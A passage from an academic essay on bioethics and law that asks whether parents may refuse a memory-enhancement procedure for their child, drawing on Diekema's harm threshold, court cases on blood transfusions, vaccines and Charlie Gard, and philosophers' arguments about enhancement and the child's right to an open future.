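Child B's history also shows how much uncertainty there can be in applying a harm threshold. His hemoglobin had twice fallen to 57 or 58 grams per litre, and both times he recovered without a transfusion. The Irish baby's level was 56 grams per litre. Child B's recoveries don't make the Irish order a mistake, because another child with a similar level might not recover, and a child could die while a judge waited for certainty.

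Child C, a 10-year-old girl whose parents objected to vaccines, had never been vaccinated when the family dog bit her on the wrist. Her doctors wanted to give her two injections against tetanus within four days. Her parents replied that the dog had not been eating manure, that iodine would have killed the bacteria, and that the vaccine might itself harm her. Nobody could quantify her risk, but Braid found it more than negligible, noted that about one in ten people who develop tetanus die, and ordered the injections. If her chance of infection had been 1 in 1,000, for example, her chance of dying would have been 1 in 10,000. So even a very small risk can justify overruling parents if the harm is grave enough and the remedy is as minor as two injections.

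The health board had originally also asked for two further doses, a month apart, which would have started C on the routine childhood schedule. The curator, whom the court had appointed to represent C's interests, pointed out that no emergency required them, and the board dropped the request. Braid agreed with the curator. He wrote that the court can intervene only in urgent situations, and that it may not impose whatever doctors consider best for a child against the parents' wishes. He didn't have to rule on the extra doses, so his remark is guidance and not a binding decision, but it is the most useful remark in these cases for anyone thinking about enhancement. If a court can't order long-term protection from tetanus for a healthy child, even though it is a plain medical benefit, it could hardly order an enhancement such as improved memory.

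Diekema had used nearly the same example in 2004. He thought a state could insist on a tetanus vaccine for a child with a deep, dirty wound, but could not add a chickenpox vaccine at the same visit. Scottish judges state their rule in terms of the child's best interests, so Braid's opinion also supports Diekema's claim that courts cite best interests but apply something closer to a harm threshold.

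### The change in Witness teaching

Jehovah's Witnesses changed their teaching on blood twice within six months of 2026. On March 20 they began to allow members to have their own blood stored and returned to them. In *I was pressured into refusing a blood transfusion aged 11*, Kalus (2026) reported that former members called the new rules "nonsense", since Witnesses still could not accept blood from anyone else. One of them, Beatrice Jones, was 11 when she learned she needed a potentially lifesaving transfusion.

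The larger change came on September 18, in Jehovah's Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components*. Red cells, white cells, plasma and platelets from another person are now matters of individual conscience, but whole blood remains forbidden. The movement's stated reason is that the Bible does not comment on such decisions. It had already applied this reasoning to smaller blood fractions and to a patient's own blood.

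Child A's parents had refused red cells and the other main components. Four weeks after Braid published his opinion, their religion stopped requiring them to refuse these. Neither the boy's cancer nor what blood would do for him had changed. A later revision can't help a child who has died because of a teaching, which strengthens Rutledge's point that children should live long enough to choose their own martyrdom. The change also means that parents' certainty is weak evidence about what their group will believe when the child is grown.

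The earlier refusals may still have been sincere. A Witness parent can also keep refusing platelets, now as a matter of personal conscience. The announcement does not mention parents who decide for a child. Paul Gillies, the movement's spokesman, said that congregations do not get involved in decisions of conscience. Jones's story is a reason to wait to see whether families find that to be true.

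On Diekema's view, the change would not affect any court order, because his seventh condition excludes the parents' reasons. A child who needs red cells needs them just as much whether her parents are obeying a church, following their own consciences or misunderstanding the disease. The Irish Times' *Judge orders potentially life-saving medication for girl against mother’s wishes* (2026) describes a fitting Irish case from November 2026, in which a mother did not accept that her teenage daughter had epilepsy and blamed "electromagnetic" forces for her seizures. The High Court authorized the medication, with the father's support, and the legal test was a failure of parental duty.

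The harm threshold has no advantage over the best-interests standard in how it treats parents' religious reasons for refusing treatment. Diekema objects that a judge who applies the best-interests standard to a Jehovah's Witness family ignores the parents' belief that a transfusion could deprive their child of salvation. But a judge who applies the harm threshold ignores it too. If the parents were right, eternal loss would be a far greater harm than death, and refusing the transfusion would protect the child. A court has to disregard this belief because it has no way to test it, and because a state that accepted such a claim from one religion would have to accept such claims from all of them. Those are good reasons, but disregarding the belief still isn't neutral between the parents and the doctors.

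Suppose the six-year-old's parents refuse the memory procedure because their church forbids it. The church may lift the ban before she grows up, or she may leave the church, and she will have lost little if she can still have the procedure then. Secular opinion also changes, and people who welcomed better memories might come to regret them, but a child who had the procedure could not have it reversed.

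### The memory procedure under the same conditions

The parents' refusal leaves the girl with an ordinary memory, which is not a serious harm by any item on Feinberg's list. Diekema requires every condition to hold, so that alone would rule out overruling the parents. No harm is imminent either. If the procedure stopped working at age seven, the deadline would be for gaining a benefit. The procedure also can't be necessary to prevent harm when there is no harm to prevent, and the least intrusive option is to ask her again when she is older.

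The procedure comes closer to meeting the conditions that concern the treatment itself, since it is safe and effective by stipulation. But Diekema counts damage to the family among the harms of interfering. He also requires proof that a treatment prevents the harm in question, and evidence that this procedure improves memory would not prove that.

If similar cases must be treated alike, a state that forced the procedure on this girl would have to force it on every other child whose parents declined, since almost every child has an unenhanced memory. Most parents today would surely not call that reasonable. Gillam would presumably reach the same result more quickly, because parents who pass up an improvement are well inside the zone of discretion.

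Diekema wrote his conditions for courts and child protection agencies. A provider acting alone has less authority than either, so if the state may not overrule parents who refuse an enhancement, neither may a provider.

None of the eight conditions mentions what the child wants. That doesn't matter for a baby, but the fifteen-year-old who asks for the procedure gets the same answer as the six-year-old who has no settled opinion, because his parents' refusal doesn't seriously harm him either. Any claim he has must come from his own power to consent, as in *Gillick*. If his parents want the procedure and he refuses, the harm threshold limits them only if the procedure itself would harm him.

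### Harmed compared with what?

Diekema's paper could support more than one baseline for harm. Feinberg's list refers to the normal functioning of the body. Diekema also tells doctors to ask whether a refusal makes serious harm more likely "as compared to other options", which could mean comparing how the child fares with how she might have fared. He cites a definition of neglect as failure to provide the minimum care a community will tolerate, and that minimum depends partly on how other families raise their children.

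These baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about enhancement, though they seldom do about sick children. A girl who bleeds to death, for example, is worse off by any of them.

Suppose unenhanced children average 100 on a memory test, about two-thirds score between 85 and 115, and the procedure adds 30 points to anyone's score. The six-year-old scores 100 and has 20 classmates, whose memories had the usual spread before any of them was enhanced. Suppose too that good and bad memories are equally common among the children whose parents choose the procedure.

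| Classmates enhanced | Points below normal | Points below what she could have had | Points below classmates' average | Classmates likely to have a better memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 (5%) | 0 | 30 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 of 20 (25%) | 0 | 30 | 7.5 | 12.4 |
| 10 of 20 (50%) | 0 | 30 | 15 | 14.8 |
| 15 of 20 (75%) | 0 | 30 | 22.5 | 17.2 |
| 19 of 20 (95%) | 0 | 30 | 28.5 | 19.1 |

Her distance from her classmates' average is 30 points multiplied by the share of classmates who have had the procedure. The last column uses the chance that each classmate remembers better than she does, which is about 98 in 100 if the classmate is enhanced and 50 in 100 if not.

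If a court treated a shortfall of 20 points as serious harm, her parents would never seriously harm her by the standard of normal functioning. By the standard of what she could have had, they would do so in every row, even if she were the only child offered the procedure. Compared with her classmates, she is not seriously harmed when 13 of them have had the procedure, because the gap is 19.5 points, but she is when a fourteenth has it and the gap becomes 21 points. Had the procedure added only 15 points, the shortfall could never have reached 20.

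Measuring harm against what was possible is too broad a test, because it would make every missed advantage an injury, including the lack of a college education, which Diekema says parents need not provide. Parents who accepted a 30-point improvement would harm their daughter by refusing a 40-point one. Diekema's words can also be read more modestly. Death is a serious harm whatever the alternatives, and comparing the options shows whether a refusal makes death more likely. On this reading, the alternatives affect the probability of a harm, but an ordinary memory doesn't become a harm because a better one was possible.

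Comparing a child with normal functioning gives the better answer about the six-year-old, but it fails in other cases. Imagine a girl who scores 130 and catches an infection that will lower her score by 30 points unless she takes antibiotics. If her parents refuse the antibiotics, she ends up at 100, which is normal. Most people would still say that the refusal had seriously harmed her. The natural explanation is that she had an excellent memory and lost it. So it seems fairest to compare a child with her own condition before the decision, provided that condition was good enough. A girl who stays at 100 has lost nothing, at least while the world around her stays the same.

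### When nearly everyone else is enhanced

In the last row of the table, all her classmates have had the procedure. Her memory, which was average before they had it, is now worse than about 98 in 100 of theirs, although her parents have behaved no differently since the first family agreed to it. In the earlier example, a child had to score that badly before the procedure started to look like treatment.

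A critic can object that the harm threshold then moves with custom, so that a majority can make its own preferences compulsory by acting on them. If 95 percent of parents had their children's ears pinned back, it would be absurd to say that the other 5 percent were abusing theirs. Diekema's last condition makes the problem worse, because parents who have nearly all chosen a procedure would probably agree that imposing it on the one family that refused was reasonable. But families that differ from their neighbors, like the Amish, most need a rule to protect them.

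One reply is that harm often depends on what other people do, and this is not usually seen as a problem. In Diekema's example, an unvaccinated child is unlikely to catch measles in a community where nearly every child has had the vaccine, so her parents' refusal does her little harm. In an epidemic, the same refusal may put her in serious danger. Unlike refusing a vaccine, refusing the memory procedure may become more harmful to a child as more of her peers have it. In both cases, parents have to decide given what other people are actually doing.

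This reply works only if the girl suffers something worse than a low rank. Somebody comes last in every class, and that alone doesn't justify a court order. She can be twentieth out of 21 and still learn as much as her mother did, unless schools speed up until an ordinary memory becomes a handicap. Saunders would mark this difference with a sufficiency threshold, under which the question is whether a child's situation is good enough, whether or not anyone has harmed her. Leaving a child's ears unpinned would never put her below that threshold, but going without memory enhancement might, once ordinary life required more memory than an unenhanced person had.

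Even then, Diekema's conditions would give the parents a defense. Before forcing the procedure on the child, a state would have to try any less intrusive measure that would prevent the harm. A state that runs schools has many options, such as requiring recorded lessons, written instructions and longer exams. These are minor measures compared with altering a child over her parents' objections, and they would also be fairer, because the school changed its pace.

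The critic could still raise a case where none of this is enough, because employers and everyone else have come to rely on memories that unenhanced people don't have, and the procedure works only in childhood. A defender of the harm threshold should accept that refusing the procedure would then be a serious harm, as basic as the refusal of all schooling that Justice White would not have excused in *Yoder*. Showing that a family had reached that point would take far more evidence than the 95 percent figure in the table, which records only who has had the procedure and not whether people can still live well without it.

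## The view that the child's interests should decide

Under a harm threshold, the six-year-old's parents may refuse, for almost any reason, a procedure that would improve her memory. Some philosophers think this leaves out what matters most to her. They argue that if the procedure is safe and would make her life go better, she has an interest in having it, even though she is already healthy. On this view, the right decision is whichever one is best for her, so parents are wrong to turn down something good for her.

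English courts also ask what is best for a child when parents and doctors disagree about treatment. But the judges write mostly about who should make the final decision, while the philosophers write mostly about what parents owe their children. These questions are different because parents can fail in a duty without anyone else gaining the right to intervene.

### From curing disease to raising ability

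The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu, in *Genetic Interventions and the Ethics of Enhancement of Human Beings*, starts from what parents already owe a sick child. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Parents ought to treat and prevent disease in their children when they safely can.
2. Disease is bad because of what it does to a life. It hurts, it frustrates what people want, and it keeps them from worthwhile activities.
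3. So the duty in the first step is really a duty to promote the child's well-being.
4. Some enhancements would raise a healthy child's well-being.
5. It makes no moral difference whether parents do this through schooling and diet or by changing the child's body directly.
6. So parents ought to give their children those enhancements when they are safe.

Savulescu supports the fourth step with what Allen Buchanan and his colleagues call all-purpose goods, which are traits such as memory, patience and a sense of humour that help in nearly any life a person might choose. He supports the fifth step by pointing out that upbringing changes biology too. Rats engineered to develop Huntington's disease stayed healthy when researchers kept them among mazes and coloured rings. Permanent effects are also not unique to biological interventions, since it may be impossible to unlearn how to ride a bicycle.

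The third step is the easiest to resist. Someone can agree that disease is bad because it lowers well-being and still think that a parent's duty stops once the child has enough. Savulescu responds by comparing two families. The Neglectful Parents have a brilliant son who needs a cheap dietary supplement to stay brilliant, but they don't give it to him and he becomes average. The Lazy Parents have an average son whom the same supplement would make brilliant, but they don't make the effort to give it to him. Savulescu thinks both couples act equally wrongly, because in both cases a boy who could have been brilliant is average.

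One can object that only the first boy lost anything, which is the baseline problem again. But even if the two couples are equally at fault, their only reason for not acting is laziness, and Savulescu himself says he is assuming no other moral considerations. The example therefore doesn't show that parents are at fault if they refuse an enhancement because they fear their daughter will never again forget a quarrel.

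John Harris, a philosopher at the University of Manchester, goes further and writes in *Getting better all the time* that denying someone a beneficial enhancement breaches both the duty to do good and the duty not to harm. Habermas objected that a child can't consent to being enhanced. Harris replies that she can't consent to a vaccination either, or to growing up without the advantages her parents turned down. That seems right, and it means consent can't settle the six-year-old's case either way.

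But Harris's conclusion depends partly on how he defines "enhancement." A hostile review of his *Enhancing Evolution* in The New Atlantis (2008) points out that he counts a change as an enhancement only if it is an improvement. On that definition, nobody could be against enhancement without being against good things. The memory procedure certainly raises an ability, but the girl's parents and the provider disagree about whether it is an enhancement in Harris's sense.

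### Two more modest duties

Christopher Freiman argues in *Why Parents Should Enhance Their Children* that parents have an obligation to enhance their children unless something outweighs it. He limits this obligation to children who already exist, so his argument fits the six-year-old better than arguments about choosing embryos do.

Larry Herzberg (2007), in *Genetic Enhancement and Parental Obligation*, sets three conditions for an obligation to enhance. The enhancement must cost the parents and everyone else almost nothing, relieve some normal burden of life, and not reduce the child's autonomy. In his main example, a couple are about to conceive a child by IVF, and a doctor offers a safe and nearly free procedure that would make the child unusually resistant to disease. Herzberg thinks they must accept. He argues that they expose the child to illness by having her, and that it is wrong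 to impose burdens on someone without her consent when one could easily avoid doing so. He compares a couple who refuse to a company that sends an employee to drive on dangerous streets but leaves its safest car in the garage.

It's hard to say whether a better memory would qualify. Herzberg excludes pure benefits, such as making ordinary pleasures more intense. A better memory could relieve small burdens of a normal life, such as forgetting names and rereading the same page, but learning Greek in half the time looks more like a pure benefit. Herzberg calls cognitive enhancement controversial and bases his case on the immune system.

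### A reason, a duty and a power to overrule

It is easy to confuse three claims: that parents have a reason to enhance their child, that parents who refuse do something wrong, and that other people may overrule the refusal. Savulescu does not distinguish the first two when he says that we have "a moral obligation or moral reason" to enhance ourselves and our children.

A parental reason to enhance a child makes refusal wrong only given two further premises: that nothing outweighs the reason, and that no other way of helping the child would do as well. Lisa Bortolotti accepts that parents have moral reasons to enhance but denies that they must use any particular method, and her examples of enhancing strategies include music lessons. Parents who refuse the memory procedure and spend every evening reading with their daughter are also acting on the reason to improve her life. Freiman accepts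 that the reason can be outweighed, since he calls it "defeasible", and Herzberg's conditions mostly remove anything that could outweigh it. Savulescu supplies the two premises only for cases as simple as that of the Lazy Parents.

Showing that parents have wronged their child is not enough to show that someone else may overrule them. Parents who repeatedly break promises to their child wrong her, but nobody thinks a neighbour may therefore take over. A person who wants to overrule parents also needs to show that he is likely to judge better than they do, that interfering will do more good than harm, and that the decision is his to make.

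Savulescu writes that when an intervention has to happen early in life, the decision should be left to parents, who have wide freedom to act on their own idea of a good life for the child. Harris, as quoted in The New Atlantis, holds what he calls a democratic presumption that citizens should be free to choose by their own values unless there is serious, real and present danger to others or to society. The girl is another person, so the exception could in principle cover her, but an ordinary memory is hardly a serious danger. The two best-known defenders of a duty to enhance would therefore both let her parents refuse.

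Robert Sparrow (2011), in *A Not-So-New Eugenics*, argues that Harris and Savulescu aren't entitled to stop there. He reads both as consequentialists, who judge acts by how much well-being results. For a consequentialist, a right to decide should be respected only when that does more good than overriding it. If enhancements bring large gains, some pressure on parents will sometimes do more good than harm. The pressure needn't start with force, and Sparrow thinks Harris and Savulescu should at least be campaigning for a national "better babies" programme, with advertising and financial rewards. He says this as a critic, hoping that there is no duty to enhance.

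He also explains that both have avoided the problem by writing largely about embryo selection. A couple who pick a less gifted embryo harm nobody, since the child they have would otherwise not exist, so Mill's rule about harm to others protects them. The rule gives much weaker protection to the parents of a living six-year-old, because she will be worse off if they refuse something good for her. Savulescu's principle of "procreative liberty" was made for people deciding what kind of child to have, rather than for parents of an existing child.

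Tim Fowler's *In Defence of State Directed Enhancement* supplies the missing premise by comparing enhancement with school. Liberal states make school compulsory, fund it and set much of the curriculum, and few people want to leave all of that to parents again. If enhancement and education are morally alike, Fowler argues, a state may sometimes require an enhancement that the parents oppose. He treats the case of the Amish parents in *Yoder* as a warning of what happens when a state gives way. He answers the charge that this revives the eugenics of the 1930s by imagining a country whose fascist government once ran racist schools. Its citizens would be silly to refuse all state schooling for that reason, he argues, because the fault lay in what the old schools taught.

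Fowler's strict conditions require an enhancement to be cheap, effective and widely available, and to help children become autonomous adults. He also leaves parents considerable room, because a child benefits from closeness to parents who share their enthusiasms with her. But he doesn't say what should happen to those who disobey. A state could make the memory procedure compulsory through small fines, as Wisconsin did with schooling, without physically forcing it on any child. An argument for fining parents doesn't by itself justify carrying out the procedure while they object. Schooling offers no close parallel for that, because a child can later reject what a teacher told her but couldn't reverse the change to her memory.

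### The Charlie Gard case

English courts claim the power to overrule parents without first requiring proof of serious harm. The best-known example is *Great Ormond Street Hospital v Yates*. Charlie Gard appeared healthy at birth in August 2016, but he had a rare inherited disease that depletes the DNA in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy. Ten months later, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Determination of application for permission to appeal* (2017), he couldn't move his arms or legs or breathe unaided, and the disease had severely affected his brain. His parents, Constance Yates and Chris Gard, wanted to take him to the United States, where a doctor was willing to try nucleoside therapy, an experimental treatment. In February 2017 the hospital asked the High Court to declare that it would be lawful, and in Charlie's best interests, to withdraw his ventilator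 and give him palliative care.

The High Court's *Great Ormond Street Hospital v Yates & Ors* describes best interests as covering "medical, emotional, and all other welfare issues". Judges start from a strong presumption in favour of prolonging life, but other considerations can rebut it. Charlie Gard's parents accepted that his life as it was, lying still and breathing through a machine, was not worth sustaining, so the case depended on whether the treatment they wanted could improve it. The judge put the potential benefit at zero and ruled for the hospital. The European Court of Human Rights quoted the passage on potential benefit when the parents took their case there.

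On appeal, the parents argued that the judge had used the wrong test. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Alternative treatment for seriously ill child not in his best interests* (2017) explains that they thought a hospital could interfere only if the child would otherwise be likely to suffer significant harm. They also argued that when two parents agreed, they alone could judge the child's best interests. They modelled their test on the Children Act 1989, under which a local authority can't take a child into care without showing actual or likely significant harm.

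The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in May and added that Charlie was suffering significant harm in any case. In June the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal. It held that there was no arguable case that the courts lacked the power to decide or should decide by anything other than Charlie's best interests. English law applies the harm requirement to taking children from their parents, but not to disputes over treatment. Charlie died in July 2017. The parents of another very ill boy, Alfie Evans, put the same argument to the Supreme Court in 2018 and also lost.

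Lawyers and ethicists still disagree about whether the courts were right. The Transparency Project's *The Supreme Court is wrong on Charlie Gard and withdrawal of treatment* objects mainly to the word "unarguable". Charlie's parents had a privately funded offer to keep him alive, and the author thinks it was at least arguable that a state should have to show significant harm before bringing about his death. It looks odd that such proof is required to move a child to a foster home but not to turn off his ventilator. Campaigners have proposed a "Charlie's Law" that would write a harm threshold into the statute.

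Defenders of the present test can answer that a care order shifts control over nearly everything in a child's life, while a treatment order settles one question and leaves the rest to his parents. A threshold would also make a judge decide exactly how much a baby is suffering before she could ask what would be best for him. A middle position keeps the test but ensures that families and hospitals are offered mediation before they go to court.

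*Yates* doesn't settle which of the two standards should apply, because the appeal judges thought Charlie's situation met both. The standards could lead to different decisions about enhancement. A refusal may not cause enough harm to meet the harm threshold and still not be the best decision for the girl, and a judge who took the best-interests test literally could order the memory procedure on that basis. It is unclear whether an English judge would. Nobody in *Yates* was asking a court to impose a benefit on a healthy child, and Diekema found that American judges who speak of best interests mostly step in when a life is at risk. A judge deciding about a dying baby can also start from the presumption in favour of prolonging life, but there is no similar presumption in favour of improving a six-year-old's memory.

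### Can anyone say what is best?

The ethicist Ronald Green doubts that enhancements reliably make lives better. In the Hastings Center's *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to Genetically Enhance our Children?*, he compares his own life with those of two college roommates. Green had the highest marks and became an academic. John also graduated with honours, went to a leading law school and became mayor of his home town. Harry got straight Cs, joined a minor firm, drifted into mergers and acquisitions when it was still an obscure branch of law, and grew very rich. Green argues that nobody could have predicted these outcomes from their abilities, and that a memory far above normal might not improve a life at all.

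The point is stronger than the anecdote, which only compares three men who were all able enough to get into Brown University. Parents are also right to send children to school without knowing how their lives will turn out, because an education improves the odds. Savulescu could say the same about memory, but we have centuries of experience with schooling and none with engineered memory. *Good parents would not fulfil their obligation to genetically enhance their unborn children* (2011) similarly argues that there isn't enough evidence to establish the duty Harris asserts. Green mentions animal studies in which better learning came with greater sensitivity to pain. The memory example rules out side effects of that kind, but the girl could still remember more, just as promised, and enjoy her life less.

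Even with perfect predictions, people would disagree about which life was best. Savulescu says we can see why disease is bad without choosing a theory of the good life, because pain and disability make a life worse on all of them. This argument is harder to make about memory. If knowledge is good in itself, a better memory is probably good for her. If only happiness counts, it depends on what she remembers and how she feels about it. If getting what she wants is what counts, nobody can know yet, because at six she hasn't formed most of the wants that will matter to her.

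Sparrow raises a more troubling version of this objection. What is best for a child depends on where she lives, and in a racist or sexist society the traits that make life go well include being white and male. A parent guided only by the child's interests would choose those traits. Savulescu answers that we should change the society rather than the child, and surely he's right. But the child's interests alone don't support that answer, since she may grow up before the society changes.

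Some gains also cancel out when everyone receives them. If 100 children apply for 20 places at a selective school and every one of them gains 30 points on a memory test, the same 20 get in. Savulescu accepts that a change isn't worth having if it brings no gain in well-being or opportunity, and gives height as an example of a trait people might pursue to no purpose. He adds that intelligence is different because it helps people understand themselves and others as well as compete. Memory also has uses beyond competition, since the children who miss out on the school can still learn a language more easily. Fowler's solution is to enhance everyone together, so that they all get this part of the benefit and nobody loses a place. A provider that offers the procedure to every child should therefore exclude the competitive gain when it estimates what the girl stands to lose, because its own offers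 would cancel that gain.

Another objection, familiar from Ross and Diekema, is that the standard is too demanding. Green says giving a child "the best life" goes beyond a parent's duty, and he doesn't think he was obliged to spend everything he had on private schools. Nobody thinks parents must find the best possible diet for a child either, as long as she eats properly.

Most defenders of the duty respond by limiting what it demands of parents. Mark Neunder (2005), in *Can Genetic Enhancement Be Obligatory?*, holds that parents must enhance only if they reasonably can. They needn't reduce the family to poverty, but having to miss a trip to Disneyland doesn't excuse them. Herzberg argues against the idea that normal is good enough. If two birthday presents cost about the same and Jill would much prefer one, it makes no sense to buy her the other just because it's perfectly normal. The point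 holds for presents, but Herzberg concedes that an irrational choice isn't always an immoral one. Sparrow would reply that people who reject normal as the stopping point have to name another, and that it's hard to see what it could be.

The memory procedure takes one session, so the objection about burden is weak against that single offer. It is much stronger against the general rule, because the provider could return next month with an offer to improve her concentration.

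### What this means for the six-year-old

Savulescu says that an intervention on a child should be delayed whenever she can later decide for herself, and he makes this a condition of ethical enhancement for anyone too young to choose. By his own rule, a procedure that will work as well at 18 as at 6 should wait. Someone who cared only about the child's interests might object that she would go through all her school years without a benefit she could have had. On that view, waiting is justified only if the value of choosing for herself makes up for that loss.

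If the procedure works only on a young brain, delaying it means the girl can never have it. Savulescu would then leave the choice to her parents, though he would think less of them if they refused without a good reason. Herzberg's duty would be in doubt even if ordinary forgetting counts as a burden, because he counts any loss of welfare or infringement of rights as a cost, and carrying out the procedure against her parents' wishes would be unlikely to avoid such costs. Only Fowler's argument could support compulsion, but it concerns laws for a whole society in which the procedure has become common, and it gives a provider no authority to act alone on one girl.

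Someone who still wanted to decide purely by the child's interests would have to be very sure that an enhancement would suit her before overruling her parents. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a procedure adds 10 points to her lifetime well-being if a better memory suits her and takes away 10 if it doesn't, and that she can have it only now. Parents who are willing to go ahead need to think it more likely than not that it will suit her. A provider who overrules unwilling parents also damages the family, whichever way the procedure turns out. If that damage lowers her well-being by 4 points, the provider needs to be more than 70 percent confident that the procedure will suit her. If it lowers her well-being by 10 points or more, no degree of confidence would be enough.

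The same calculation shows why a judge deciding by best interests can order a blood transfusion with much less certainty. If saving the child's life is worth 1,000 points and the other figures stay the same, a chance of about 1.4 percent that the transfusion will save it is enough.

The sum changes again if the girl can have the procedure at 18, because acting now then gains her only the twelve years in between. If the 10 points are spread evenly over another 80 years of life, those twelve years are worth 1.5, which is less than the 4 points lost by overruling her parents. Even a provider who was certain that the procedure would suit her should therefore not perform it now. The result would change only if more than 40 percent of the lifetime benefit came during her school years, which isn't absurd for a better memory, and the provider would still have to be nearly certain. That certainty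 would be hard to reach, because her parents have known her for six years and think that forgetting is what lets her sleep.

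## The view that the choice should be kept for the child

Savulescu would delay an intervention whenever the child can later decide about it for herself. Some philosophers make this their central point, arguing that the choice of a permanently better memory belongs to the adult the six-year-old will become, and that everyone else should keep it open for her. The usual source is Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future".

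People have used this right to argue for waiting, but others have used it to argue for intervening early, because a child who gains an ability can do more with her life. If the procedure works only on a young brain, waiting also takes the choice away from her.

### Rights held in trust

*Vaccination & an Open Future* (Feldman 2021) sets out Feinberg's scheme for sorting rights by who can hold them. Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Only adults have certain others, such as the right to practice a religion, which makes sense only for someone with religious convictions. Children have claims to food, shelter and protection because they depend on other people. They also have what Feinberg called rights-in-trust. These resemble an adult's rights of choice, but other people must save them for the child until she is old enough to use them. Someone can violate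 these rights even before she reaches that age.

Feinberg's example is a two-month-old baby's right to walk down a public sidewalk. The baby can't walk yet, but anyone who cut off his legs would already be violating that right. Millum quotes this example in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* in order to criticize it. Dena Davis, a bioethicist who extended Feinberg's idea to genetics, gives the example of sterilizing a child, who could then never exercise an adult's right to have children.

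Parents have the most opportunities to violate these rights, since they make most of a child's decisions. Feinberg thought the state, as *parens patriae*, should protect the child against them. But he also thought the state should ideally be neutral, letting the widest and most random assortment of influences reach the child without pushing her toward any of them. A government that steered every child into one way of life would therefore wrong children much as a domineering parent does. A provider who permanently altered a child's brain could also violate these rights, if the change removed a choice she would otherwise have had as an adult.

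This view still allows parents to overrule their children. Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, uses Feinberg's principle to defend parents who make their children eat vegetables, or who refuse a request for a tattoo or a vasectomy. Feinberg wrote that respect for the future adult "often requires preventing his free choice now". Darby adds that being allowed to forbid a tattoo doesn't give parents a right to impose one.

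The right can therefore count against the fifteen-year-old who wants the memory procedure. His parents could say they are protecting the man of 25 who might wish he hadn't had it. The boy has a partial answer in Feinberg's view that a child contributes to making his own character "in ever-increasing degree", with no single moment when he takes over from his parents. By 15, the boy has been shaping his character for years, so the adult his parents claim to be protecting will be partly of his own making.

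### How open does a future have to be?

Feinberg never specified how many options a child must have when she grows up, and Millum distinguishes three readings of his view. On the strong reading, a child has a right to every option that an adult might permissibly choose, as far as feasible. On the moderate reading, she has a right only to a reasonable range of options, or to some especially important ones. On the weak reading, she has a right only to develop into someone who can make her own decisions.

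On the strong reading, the girl's parents might have to accept the memory procedure, because a better memory would make some careers and pleasures easier to reach. On the moderate reading they may refuse it, because people with ordinary memories already have a reasonable range of lives to choose from. They may also refuse it on the weak reading, for the same reason that Ross didn't have to count a better memory as a basic need.

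Feinberg's words often suggest the strong reading, as when he wrote of children reaching maturity with "as many open options, opportunities, and advantages as possible". Millum argues that this can't be right. Giving every child the means to do whatever adults are free to do, including publishing a newspaper, would ruin parents or exhaust the state's funds. Even a rule that parents must avoid closing options would be too strict. In one of his examples, a sect admits only people whom it baptized as infants, and its leader offers to baptize Graeme's six-month-old daughter at home for free. Graeme refuses, so his daughter can never join. In another, Shamina takes a good job in a new city, where her son's school is adequate but teaches no music and one fewer language than his old one. It's hard to believe that either parent has violated their child's rights.

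Most philosophers who cite Feinberg hold the moderate view. Millum finds it plausible but objects that nothing in Feinberg's argument leads to it. Feinberg seemed to offer a method of listing what adults have a right to choose and saving all of it for the child. Anyone who wants to save only the important options needs some other way to identify them, and that reasoning, rather than Feinberg's, then determines what is saved.

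Millum also thinks the method fails at its first step. We have to respect what autonomous people decide now, and a small child isn't yet autonomous. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, she may take it, even though he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. Similarly, a girl will have a right to decide at 18, but that doesn't show that deciding for her at six violates that right. A defender of Feinberg can reply that the memory procedure will still affect her at 18, when her consent does count. That is a good reason to be careful about permanent changes, but not to forbid them all, since every upbringing makes some.

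The example of the baby's legs supports this view less than it seems to. Millum points out that cutting them off would violate the baby's right to bodily integrity even if nobody expected him ever to walk. It would also destroy a capacity, whereas parents who refuse the memory procedure leave their daughter's capacities as they are. If the example applies here at all, it counts against a provider who wants to operate on her without permission. Millum (2025) goes further in *No right to an open future* and argues that there is no distinctive right of this kind. He thinks that when a claim made in its name is justified, the child's interests or her other, less controversial rights already support it.

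### No upbringing leaves everything open

The philosopher Claudia Mills makes a more practical objection, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents* summarizes. Parents can't avoid steering their children, because encouraging one kind of life means closing off others. Mills therefore prefers to say that parents foster or inhibit options, rather than that options are open or shut. Feldman gives the example of a boy who discovers ice hockey too late to become good enough for the National Hockey League. His parents may have spent the earlier years taking him to violin lessons, and nobody would say they had wronged him.

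Mills adds that how open a future looks depends on who is judging it. Outsiders notice that an Amish child is unlikely to become a doctor, while her parents notice that she could become a farmer, blacksmith or woodworker. She can also choose to live in a close religious community that she has known since birth, a choice that a child raised in a city will probably never have. So a state or a provider that wants to give a child the most options has to decide which ones are worth having, and families disagree about that.

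Darby answers that changing a body is different from forming a mind. Davis points out that someone raised as a secular Jew can become a Roman Catholic, although the change will never be quite complete. Nobody can restore a lost body part in the same way. The difference is real, but it is one of degree, as Savulescu's example of riding a bicycle showed. A girl who started violin at four also can't recover the time she spent practising.

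A more modest rule survives. Davis writes that good parents leave the child as much latitude as possible when a choice is irreversible, or when they can postpone it until the child is old enough to decide. Under this rule, as under Savulescu's rule about delay, the six-year-old's parents should wait only if the procedure will still work when she is 18.

### More abilities, or a choice she never made

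Lotz (2006), in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, observes that people often invoke this right against cloning, genetic selection and genetic engineering, but disagree about how these would threaten it. Davis thinks it wrong for parents to use genetic manipulation to ensure that a child has the traits they want, because this denies the child autonomy. She is partly concerned about parents' expectations, and argues that even choosing a child's sex strengthens the parents' ideas about how a boy or girl should behave and makes those ideas harder to escape. Parents who had arranged for their daughter to have an excellent memory might also find it hard to watch her become a gardener.

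The right to an open future can also support the opposite conclusion. Feldman uses it against parents who refuse vaccines, arguing that if children have this right, they are entitled to more access to vaccination than some American states now give them. He connects the right to what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, which are useful whatever a person plans to do with her life. Savulescu describes memory in almost the same way. Someone who accepted both claims could say that the six-year-old's parents are withholding something the child could use in nearly any future.

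Counting options doesn't settle whether the girl should have the procedure, because the options may not be equally important to her. A simple count favors the procedure, which would give her a better chance at dozens of occupations and take away only the possibility of living with an ordinary memory. But being able to forget a humiliation could matter more to her than being able to learn a fifth language.

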